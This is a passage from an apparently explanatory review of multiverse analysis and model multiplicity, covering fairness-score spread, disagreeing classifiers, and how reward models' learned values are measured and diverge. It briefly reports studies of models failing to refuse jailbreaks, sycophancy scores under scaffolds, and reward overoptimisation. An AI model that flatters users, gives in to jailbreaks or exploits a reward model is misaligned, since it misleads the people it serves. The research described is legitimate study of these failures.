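
To find the choices behind the spread, Simson and colleagues used functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA). It writes the score in each universe as a sum:

score = overall average + an effect for each choice + an extra effect for each pair of choices + … + an extra effect for all nine together

Each term's share is its variance divided by the total variance. Nine choices produce 511 terms. The three largest shares were 0.375 for the way of splitting the data, 0.313 for the combination of split and cutoff, and 0.081 for the cutoff alone. None of the other 508 terms had a share above 0.008.

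The average scores published by Simson and colleagues make it possible to follow the calculation for these three terms.

| Cutoff | Split balanced by insurance status | The other three splits |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.35 to 0.69 |
| All but the lowest 10 per cent | 0.99 | 0.21 to 0.25 |
| All but the lowest 25 per cent | 0.96 | 0.41 to 0.58 |

Averaged over the three cutoffs, the split balanced by insurance status scores 0.84 and the other splits score between 0.39 and 0.46. These four averages have a variance of 0.031. The averages for the cutoffs are closer together, at 0.57, 0.42 and 0.61, and have a variance of 0.007. All twelve scores behind the table have a variance of 0.064, which leaves 0.026 for the combination of split and cutoff. The variances for split, cutoff and their combination are in almost the same proportions as the published shares.

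The 10 per cent cutoff gives the worst average with one split and the best with the other three, so the fairest cutoff depends on the split.

The split hardly changes what the model has to learn, yet it has a large effect, which Simson and colleagues call surprising. One possible explanation is that the split also determines which members of very small racial groups end up in the test data. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five other seeds and found a similar spread and similar shares, so the result is not due to a single unusual split. But the option that came out worst could still have differed between seeds.

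Simson and colleagues also checked whether they had needed all 61,440 universes. They drew 50 random samples of 1 per cent, about 614 universes each, and recalculated the shares. The correlation with the full results averaged 0.996. This figure mostly reflects the three large effects, because the ordinary correlation gives them the most weight. The correlation between the rank orders of the effects was only 0.53, and reached 0.94 with a 20 per cent sample. A small sample can thus identify a few dominant choices but cannot rank the minor ones. It might also do worse in a multiverse where many choices matter about equally. Even 614 universes would be a lot of training runs for a large language model.

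### One model, 28 fairness scores

In Study 2, Simson and colleagues kept the trained models fixed and varied only how they tested them. They calculated the gaps either between all racial groups or between the white majority and everyone else combined. If they had dropped groups from training, they either kept those groups in the test data or removed them there too. They used the full test data or one of six subsets, such as a single region or only citizens. This gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate each model, and 1,720,320 scores in total.

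The highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart for 94.5 per cent of the models, and covered the full range from 0 to 1 for 5.8 per cent. A developer could therefore take almost any of these models, try a few evaluations and report one that makes it look fair. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a significant result. Other researchers had used the term for switching between fairness metrics, but here the metric stays the same. As a remedy, Simson and colleagues propose publishing the scores from every evaluation, and they warn against using a multiverse to pick the fairest-looking universe.

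Very small groups probably explain part of the spread. The score is the largest gap between any two groups, so one very small group can determine it. The smallest racial group makes up 0.01 per cent of the training data, and the two smallest together make up 0.33 per cent. If a test set of 30,000 people has the same proportions, the smallest group has three members. If only one of them is insured, the model identifies either all or none of the group's insured people, so a single prediction can move the score from near 0 to near 1.

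In a rough check using the model that Simson and colleagues chose as typical, the unfairness score was 0.64 on the full test data with all groups separate. Removing the two smallest groups, which make up a third of a per cent of the population, reduced the score to 0.33, so about half of the measured unfairness depended on them. Combining all minorities into one group reduced it to 0.02. That further drop needs another explanation, such as differences between larger minorities that cancel out in the combined average.

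The extreme figure of 94.5 per cent therefore doesn't measure how uncertain fairness scores usually are. A metric that gave less weight to tiny groups, or included a margin of error for each group, would probably vary less. But dropping small groups to get a stable number would hide any real harm to them, and Simson and colleagues strongly advise against it.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

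Researchers have also collected models that perform equally well and counted how often they disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) uses the term model multiplicity for cases where several models fit the data equally well but can differ on individual cases. The set of all such models is called the Rashomon set. Membership in a Rashomon set depends on performance, whereas membership in a multiverse depends on whether the choices behind a model are defensible, so a model can belong to one and not the other.

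The disagreement between models can be smaller than theory allows. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison. Using records of 17,542 releases, they searched for simple scoring rules that were within one percentage point of the best on their measure of training error and had similarly small differences in error rates between groups. Ten searches from different starting points yielded 78 models.

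Singh and Castillo define self-consistency for an inmate as the probability that two models drawn at random from the pool agree about that inmate. If r of K models are wrong about an inmate, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree. For a given error rate, average disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly over the inmates, which sets a lower limit on average agreement. With 78 models and an error rate of 35 per cent, close to that of the models from which the searches began, the limit is about 54 per cent.

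The actual figure was 91 per cent, and all 78 models agreed on nearly 70 per cent of inmates. The models used quite different weights but made largely the same mistakes, and they disagreed mostly about inmates close to the line between the two predictions. For these cases, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score from any model in the pool, because a wrong prediction of reoffending harms the inmate.

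It is unclear how far this result extends. Every model had to give a higher risk score for more adverse indicators and keep error rates similar across groups, and Singh and Castillo suggest that these requirements may have excluded models that would have disagreed more. Earlier studies without such requirements often found much more disagreement, including on data from COMPAS, an American risk assessment system. How much the models appear to disagree also depends on the measure. The agreement rate was 91 per cent, but for about three inmates in ten the prediction depended on which of the 78 models the prison used.

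The medical study by Lockfisch and colleagues found a much wider range of disagreement. They trained 50 models for each combination of dataset and architecture, varying only the random initial weights of the last layer. Almost none of the differences in accuracy between these models were statistically significant, but the share of cases on which at least one of the 50 disagreed ranged from 1.2 per cent for one set of blood cell images to 50 per cent for one set of breast ultrasounds. More accurate models generally agreed more, because models that are all correct must agree.

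Accuracy can also help settle disagreements. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, take the two models that differ most, use held-out data to find which is less accurate where they differ, and correct that one. Repeating this brought disagreement close to zero on several datasets with little loss of accuracy. The method requires correct answers to compare with, such as whether a loan was repaid, and a moral question on which people are evenly divided has none.

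### Language models

Most recent multiverse studies of language models vary how the models are tested rather than how they are trained, because another test takes far less compute than another training run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) examined anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it, under 2,430 specifications. These differed in the model family, the instructions, the questions, the distance and presentation of the irrelevant number, and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong, human-like anchoring to no anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher who reported results selectively could support any of these conclusions, and could even make it appear consistent across three model families.

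Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied multiverse analysis to safety tests. He gave six leading models four standard tests, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that splits a model's work into steps or among several copies of the model). The choice of test accounted for 15.1 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold for 0.5 per cent. Switching the same questions from multiple choice to open answers moved most scores by 5 to 20 percentage points, but the two formats also needed different scoring methods, which may explain some of the change.

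The 0.5 per cent for scaffolds is small because large effects in opposite directions nearly cancel when averaged over models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

When a multiverse analysis involves training, some universes may produce no usable model. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a multiverse study of text analysis in social science, reports that one fine-tuned language model failed completely in 36 cases. Published studies rarely mention such failures because researchers usually tune a model and report only the best version. Bell and colleagues lost more than half of their runs in a similar way, so researchers need to decide how to handle failed universes before training starts.

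A few teams have trained enough language models to compare sources of variation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often 150 models failed to refuse harmful requests. They attributed 49 per cent of the variance to the pretraining data, 32 per cent to the pretraining run and 19 per cent to the seed used in later training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on artificial statements about the geography of cities, changing only the seed. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of each other. After fine-tuning on a new task, their accuracy on combinations of cities unlike those in the fine-tuning data ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The least accurate models had often learned the fine-tuning examples just as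 well as the most accurate ones.

Random seeds affect some properties of a model more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested ways of training models to reason in Greek. In one large model, changing the seed had a larger effect than any change to the data or training recipe. The share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent across three seeds, but with all three the model reasoned entirely in Greek and at nearly the same length. Measuring only the language of the reasoning would have missed the seed's effect.

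## How can the values a reward model has learned be measured?

A multiverse analysis needs one or a few numbers from each universe to compare them. The fertility study used a p-value, and the study of insurance predictions used a fairness score. For a reward model, the number has to show what the model scores highly and mean the same thing for every model in the multiverse.

### Why accuracy is not enough

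A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. It does not measure what the model rewards. Two reward models with 75 per cent accuracy on the same comparisons may make the same mistakes, or they may make entirely different ones and so disagree on half of all comparisons.

A correct ranking can also have more than one explanation. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model scored two responses to a question about what mitochondria do in a cell. The short, correct response scored 1.23 and the long, wrong one scored −0.92. The model may have rewarded correctness, brevity or both.

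Huo and colleagues test which qualities of a response they can detect inside a reward model. They keep the reward model fixed and train a small classifier on the numbers the reward model computes just before its final score. The classifier predicts a label for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity. Two reward models based on small Gemma models averaged 74.6 and 74.4 per cent over these six tasks, but 74.0 and 54.5 per cent on harmlessness. Such a test shows whether the information is present, but not how the reward model uses it. The classifier could detect length equally well in a model that rewards long answers and in one that penalises them.

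### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a more direct method called exhaustive token search. Tokens are the words, word fragments and symbols from which language models build text. The method has four steps:

1. Write a prompt that asks for a value judgement in a single word, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
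2. Pair the prompt with every token in the reward model's vocabulary, as if each token were a complete answer. There are about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.
3. Run the reward model on each pair and record the score.
4. Sort the tokens from the highest score to the lowest.

The ranking is complete, so nobody has to guess in advance which answers will be interesting. But it covers only very short answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers.

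Christian and colleagues applied the method to ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench. Four used Gemma 2 as their base model and six used a version of Llama 3. Each model's average token score fell somewhere between −30.4 and 16.6, so only the models' rankings of the tokens were comparable.

The rankings differed a good deal, even between two models from the same developer trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" highest, followed by words such as "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" highest and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model's lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of computer code. Both models gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues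 suggest that the models learn to penalise these words because they appear unusually often in the unsafe responses that labellers reject.

One study compared ten reward models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where over 12,000 users had made 1.8 million pairwise choices among things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. It measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.29 between a reward model and the users, and 0.55 between two reward models, which means that two models ordered about 78 per cent of pairs the same way if there were no ties. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The gap between people and models is harder to interpret than the gap between models, because the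 users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and gave their own preferences.

### How much of the difference comes from the base model?

Christian and colleagues calculated the correlation between token rankings for each of the 45 pairs that ten models form. Using regression, they found that pairs with the same base model had more similar rankings. In a 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues attributed 27 per cent of the variance in token-rank differences to the base model (R² = 0.27).

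This figure does not isolate the base model's effect. The 2025 analysis also considered the developer, the number of parameters and how close two models were on the RewardBench leaderboard. When one regression included these three factors and the base model, closeness on the leaderboard accounted for nearly all the explanatory power, and the base model was no longer significant at the usual threshold. The best-fitting regression included both leaderboard closeness and the base model and explained 80 per cent of the variance, with coefficients of 0.69 for leaderboard closeness and 0.05 for the base model.

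Leaderboard place and base model are hard to separate in these ten models, because models with neighbouring places nearly always had the same base model. The three large Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, all six Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th, and the small Gemma model ranked 31st. Separating the two factors requires training reward models that differ only in their base model, as Christian and colleagues later did.

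### Best is not the opposite of worst

Christian and colleagues found that a reward model's ranking of tokens only partly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best. The ranking would have reversed fully if scores depended only on how good the named thing is. Code fragments scored badly as answers to both questions, while "depends", "impossible" and the rare word "sonder" (the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own) scored well on both. A token's score therefore reflects how acceptable it is as an answer to any question, as well as how well it fits the one asked.

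The framing also changed where scores were most sensitive to sentiment. For "the greatest thing ever", scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. For "the worst thing ever", the slope was steeper among negative words on average, but only five models showed this individually. Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models are less sensitive to differences among bad responses because labellers normally choose the better response rather than the worse one.

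Common words also tended to score higher. The effect was significant in all ten models for "the best thing ever" and in seven for "the worst thing ever". Differences in score between groups of words may therefore partly reflect how common the words are.

### From token ranks to values

A ranking of 128,000 tokens is too long to compare by eye across many universes. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with speeches and letters, so they built dictionaries that assign words to psychological categories. Christian and colleagues used two of these dictionaries in their 2026 paper.

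The Big Two dictionary covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It lists both virtues and vices, but Christian and colleagues used only the virtues.

To score a category of words, Christian and colleagues took the median of the words' ranks for one reward model and one prompt. If five agency words have ranks 40, 90, 200, 700 and 3,000, the model's agency rank is 200. The median keeps a single odd word from dominating, but it describes the middle of the category, while training pushes a policy toward the highest-scoring words. The researchers therefore also counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens belonged to each category. Gemma-based models averaged five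 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

Using the Big Two dictionary also involves choices. It contains word stems such as "achiev" and "win", which stand for all words that begin with them. Automatic completion would have counted "winter" as an agency word, so the researchers wrote out plausible completions by hand. This produced 963 words, including 162 nouns.

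They tested the ten reward models with 27 positive and 27 negative prompts. The table shows which family ranked each category higher.

| Category | As the best or greatest thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

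The negative prompts serve as a check, because a reward model that places a high value on communion should rank communion words high as the best thing and low as the worst. Agency, communion and care pass this check, but authority, loyalty and sanctity fail it, since the same family ranked them higher whichever question the researchers asked. The results for those three are weak evidence about values because they may reflect a general tendency to score such words higher, as with "sonder". Subtracting a word's score on the negative prompt from its score on the positive one would remove much of this tendency.

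### Comparing scores with opinion surveys

Word lists cover broad themes, but not what a reward model favours on a disputed question. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used opinion surveys for this. The study gave seven open reward models survey questions together with each possible answer, and converted the scores for the answers into shares that add up to 1 by a softmax:

share of answer c = e^(score of c) / sum of e^(score) over all answers

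It then compared these shares with those of human respondents. For answers with a natural order, the distance measures how much of one distribution has to move, and by how many steps, to match the other. The alignment score is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the largest possible distance, so a score of 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose a model scores three ordered answers 2, 1 and 0. Its shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If 50, 30 and 20 per cent of people chose these answers, its alignment is 0.86. A second model scores the answers 0.2, 0.1 and 0. It ranks them in the same order, but its shares are nearly equal, at 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and its alignment is 0.88. A model can therefore look closer to public opinion just because its scores are on a smaller scale.

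On PRISM, a dataset of conversations and feedback from people in many countries, reward models' alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Elle found that the choice of model affected alignment more than the choice of demographic group did. Some of that range may reflect the scale of the models' scores rather than the opinions.

The order of the groups was more stable. On 493 questions from American surveys, the rank correlation between models averaged 0.67, so groups that matched one model well tended to match the others. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. However, any reward model that gives the answers nearly equal shares will lie closer to groups whose answers are more evenly spread, which could produce some of this agreement. For a multiverse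 analysis, it would be safer to record which answer each model scores highest, or to put all models on a common scale first.

### Changing the response or the prompt

Another approach is to change one feature of a response and measure how the score changes. *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, a small preliminary study, does this for principles such as "The AI should tell the truth". The study used the language model GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each of 200 responses that labellers had rejected so that it followed a principle, then averaged the change in reward. The principles came from a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped to draft rules for a chatbot.

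The study covered the same Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that had put "LOVE" and "freedom" first. In this test, they differed only slightly on any given principle. One explanation is that the two models treat full responses similarly. Another is that GPT-4o-mini writes polished, well-formatted text, so nearly every rewrite raised the score regardless of the principle, and this shared gain hid the differences. *RATE*, a method for estimating the causal effect of a feature on the reward, also relies on rewrites by language models and treats their imperfections as a central problem. If a rewrite that follows the principle were compared with one that goes against it, both texts would have this polish.

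Another test is whether a reward model takes account of the prompt. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) paired similar instructions that need different answers, such as what RAM and what ROM stand for. Reward models based on LLaMa-7B, an early open model, scored the right answer above the answer to the other question in 53.6 per cent of cases. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people reached about 83. A second test kept the answer fixed and changed the question, and the models were right in 49.4 per cent of cases. This test is partly unfair, because the Bradley-Terry loss never compares scores across prompts. These models are old, but the test is still a useful first check, because if a reward model barely takes account of the prompt, its scores for answers to a question about values mean little.

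Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, trained a language model at OpenAI to describe a reward model's preferences as written grading guidelines. A second language model uses the guidelines to judge pairs of responses, and the first model is rewarded when these judgements match the reward model's. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary users, the guidelines favoured concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and a confident tone that accepted the user's premise. For one trained on the preferences of experts in OpenAI's policies, they favoured accuracy and short refusals. The two groups had also seen different prompts and responses, which may explain part of the contrast. The guidelines for the ordinary users' model reproduced only about 76 per cent of its choices, so they are better suited to suggesting what to measure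 than to measuring it.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers can also measure how much two reward models differ overall, without choosing a specific value to test in advance. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed one such measure, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Researchers had usually evaluated a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing the policy's behavior. But a policy can fail because the reward is wrong or because the training did not work, and it can succeed even with a wrong reward. For example, if a user prefers A to B to C but the model has learned the order A, C, B, the policy will correctly choose A until A becomes unavailable, and then choose C, the user's least preferred option.

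EPIC first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best, and then correlates what remains. Gleave and colleagues designed it for agents that move through a series of states. When a conversation ends after one response, their formula reduces to two steps:

1. For each prompt, subtract the average score over a set of responses from every score. This removes the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined.
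2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two models' adjusted scores, and convert it to a distance: D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

If one model scores three responses 5, 3 and 1 and another scores them 0.2, 0 and −0.2, the adjusted scores are perfectly correlated and the distance is 0. A correlation of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5, and a perfect negative correlation gives 1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains why researchers want a distance that can be zero when two reward functions give different scores but lead to the same best policies.

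The EPIC distance between two reward models depends on which responses are used to calculate it. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much a policy trained on one reward can lose under the other, but the limit is looser when the chosen responses under-represent what the policies actually do. Using a very broad set of responses creates another problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) says that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on inputs unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is "sound", a stricter standard for what a small distance must guarantee about policies.

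Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping reward models by distance and trusting larger groups more, because several methods arrived at a similar result. In a multiverse this is as risky as counting significant universes, because the researchers' list of options determines the size of each group. A distance can show that changing the base model moves a reward model further than changing the learning rate does, but not whether it moves the model towards freedom or love.

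### Separating measurement spread from training spread

All these measures involve choices of their own that can affect the result as much as a change in training does. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed this for chat models in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions, and varied only the order of the answer options and whether the model replied with a number or with text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. They also found that conclusions from an earlier study of models' preferences did not hold once a model could say it was indifferent between two outcomes.

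Reward models avoid part of this problem. They always return a score, so they cannot refuse to answer, and scoring the same text twice gives the same result apart from tiny numerical differences. But someone still has to choose the text, and that choice affects token search in at least three ways.

Prompt wording is the easiest part of the measurement to vary. In 2026, Christian and colleagues built their 27 positive prompts by combining three adjectives ("best", "greatest", "most good"), three endings such as "of all time", and three ways to request a single word. The differences in agency and communion held across these variants. But all 27 are versions of nearly the same question, and Khan and colleagues found that a chat model's match with a culture on a few issues did not reliably predict its match on others. Agreement among paraphrases therefore does not show that a result extends to,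 say, career advice.

Model families use different tokenizers to split text into tokens. A word that is one token for Gemma may be two for Llama, and a rank of 1,000 means something different in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens than in one of 256,000. Researchers can restrict the comparison to shared tokens, but only 82 of the Big Two nouns appear in lower case in both vocabularies. For a multiverse with several base models, it is better to score a fixed list of whole words, however many tokens each takes, and rank only those words.

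Answer length may matter most. Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for longer answers with high scores. In the Gemma-based model discussed above, the token "LOVE" scored 4.6, but "LOVE" with formatting marks for bold type scored 9.0. That increase is about six times the gap between "LOVE" and "miracle", another of the top single tokens. When the prompt no longer asked for one word, some of the highest-scoring answers were statements that the question was subjective. The search also found themes similar to those in the single-word results, but the researchers did not formally test whether the findings carry over to full answers.

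To tell measurement spread from training spread, one can score every reward model on the same set of prompts and split the results much as Simson and colleagues split their fairness scores:

score of model m on prompt p = overall average + effect of m + effect of p + remainder for m and p

The effect of a prompt is harmless if it raises or lowers all models' scores equally. Effects that differ between models are a problem because they change how the models compare. Suppose model A has agency scores of 10, 14 and 18 on three prompts. If model B scores 4, 8 and 12, A leads by six points on every prompt. If B instead scores 16, 8 and 0, A still leads by six points on average, but B is ahead on the first prompt.

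When the prompts are a reasonable sample of those one cares about, the share of the spread in average scores that reflects real differences between the models is

V(model) / (V(model) + V(remainder) / number of prompts)

where V stands for variance. With a model variance of 4 and a remainder of 8, a single prompt gives 0.33 and 27 prompts give 0.93. The second figure is too optimistic if the prompts are close paraphrases, because whatever they have in common does not average out. More prompts also do not replace more models. The comparison of Llama and Gemma above rests on ten reward models, not on 540 combinations of model and prompt.

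Unless researchers train each universe several times, the measured effect of a model still includes the effect of its random seed, as in the experiments by Bell and colleagues. Some measures, such as scores on single words and on full answers, are too different to average. Researchers can instead keep the trained models fixed and repeat the analysis with each measure, as Simson and colleagues did with their 28 fairness evaluations. If a different base model raises the agency score on single words but lowers it on full answers, averaging the two scores would hide the disagreement.

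## Why can reward models trained on the same data disagree?

Two teams could train reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings and still get different scores for new responses. One reason is that no number of comparisons can fully determine the scores. A more practical reason, which usually matters more, is that labellers judge only a tiny share of the responses a policy might write, and many ways of scoring the rest fit their judgements equally well.

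### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 1.5 and 0.5 lead to the same prediction as scores of 7.5 and 6.5. In general, if r(x, y) fits the preference data, so does

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. This constant is harmless when a developer uses a single reward model, because it raises all the responses to a prompt equally and so does not change which policy is best. It causes trouble when a developer combines several models. In the table below, adding 10 to both of model 1's scores changes none of its predictions, but it changes which response has the higher median.

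| | Response A | Response B | A after the shift | B after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Eisenstein and colleagues remove this freedom by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to 0.01 times the square of the sum of the two scores. The penalty is 1.96 for scores of 7.5 and 6.5 but zero for scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same gap. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for collecting preference data, uses the same kind of penalty so that disagreement within a group of reward models does not simply reflect different constants added to their scores.

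Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what else about a reward the data cannot determine. A reward is partially identifiable if several reward functions would produce exactly the same data, however much is collected. The ambiguity is harmless if all of these functions lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy.

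They prove that noisy comparisons reveal more about the underlying scores than perfectly consistent ones do. If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, any scores in that order fit. If 73 per cent of people choose A over B and 95 per cent choose B over C, the Bradley-Terry formula fixes the gaps between the scores at about 1 and 3. Unlimited noisy comparisons between complete episodes determine the episodes' total rewards, except for one constant added to all of them. For a chatbot there is a separate constant for each prompt, because labellers compare only responses to the same prompt.

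The size of the gaps between scores affects the policy because the KL penalty makes training balance a higher score against distance from the starting model. That balance depends on how much higher a response scores, whereas the order alone only identifies the best response.

These results assume that people judge every pair many times and that the noise in their judgements follows the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice, many pairs get only one judgement, so the reward model has to estimate the gaps from similar pairs. The comparisons may also not cover the situations in which developers use the reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that in this case the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another.

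### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper studied this problem across many kinds of models. Earlier work on model multiplicity had looked at similar sets of models, but this paper focused on how the models behave on data from other distributions.

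Underspecification differs from a structural problem, in which the training data favour the wrong solution. For example, one model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model that learned those photographs well would use the marks. When a pipeline is underspecified, the data do not determine which features a model uses, so identically trained models can learn different things. Training several models and comparing them can therefore expose underspecification, but not an error they all share.

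D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, it averaged 19.7 per cent, and the standard deviation was more than twenty times as large, at 2.4 points.

In another experiment, closer to the question of values, the researchers pretrained the language model BERT with five random seeds and fine-tuned each version with 20 more, which gave 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are. All of them matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how much more similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this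 difference and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Some models had therefore learned much stronger gender associations than others, and the strength of these associations had little to do with the models' accuracy.

The published statistics imply that the pretraining seed accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variance in these correlations and the fine-tuning seed for the rest. This split is imprecise because there were only five pretraining runs.

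### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues, including D'Amour and Heller, used the same design for reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The seed determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

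They studied three tasks. In the first, the reward models scored summaries of Reddit posts, and in the second, they scored an assistant's replies in a conversation. Both tasks used human comparisons. In the third, the models scored summaries of news articles for factual consistency with the articles, using labels for individual examples.

For each task and size, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues then tested them by best-of-n selection, in which a policy generates n responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16. Two models picking at random would agree 6 per cent of the time.

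| Task and size | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 70% | 45% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 65% | 39% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 66.7% (0.7) | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 68.5% (0.4) | 58% | 41% |
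| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 69.2% (0.6) | 55% | 44% |

Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time. Larger models were more accurate but did not agree much more, and larger models with the same pretraining seed agreed less than smaller ones did. Even 3 billion parameters is small by current standards, so these results do not show what happens in the largest reward models.

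Different picks may not matter much if several of the 16 responses are almost equally good, so the average scores are more informative. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the best of 64 Reddit summaries scored 2.21 points above an average summary according to the reward model that picked it. The gain was 1.96 points under reward models with the same pretraining seed and 1.68 points, or 76 per cent of the original figure, under those with different pretraining seeds. Across both tasks and all model sizes, 74 to 81 per cent of the gain remained under reward models with different pretraining seeds. The rest was specific to the reward model that made the selection.

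### Why optimisation widens the disagreement

Selecting responses by a reward model's score favours those that the model happens to overrate. Another reward model is unlikely to overrate exactly the same responses, so on average it scores the selected ones lower.

Stronger selection widens the gap between two reward models' average scores, even if the correlation between them stays the same. Suppose the two models' scores have the same spread and a linear relationship, with a correlation of ρ. If selecting by the first model raises its average score by g, the second model's average rises by ρ × g. That leaves a gap of (1 − ρ) × g, and stronger selection increases g. The results for the 3-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries fit this pattern well. The gap between models with different pretraining seeds grew from 0.15 points with two candidates to 0.53 with 64, while the second model's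 gain stayed at 76 per cent of the first's.

RLHF can also lower the correlation between reward models. Best-of-n selection only chooses among responses sampled from the starting policy, whereas RLHF changes the policy until it writes responses that were previously very unlikely. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post at regular points during RLHF and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, because the policy had become tuned to the particular reward model that trained it. Agreement was also lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds.

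It is easier to guarantee agreement on familiar inputs. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity for models that predict a number and have their errors measured by the average squared error:

average squared disagreement = 2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of their average)

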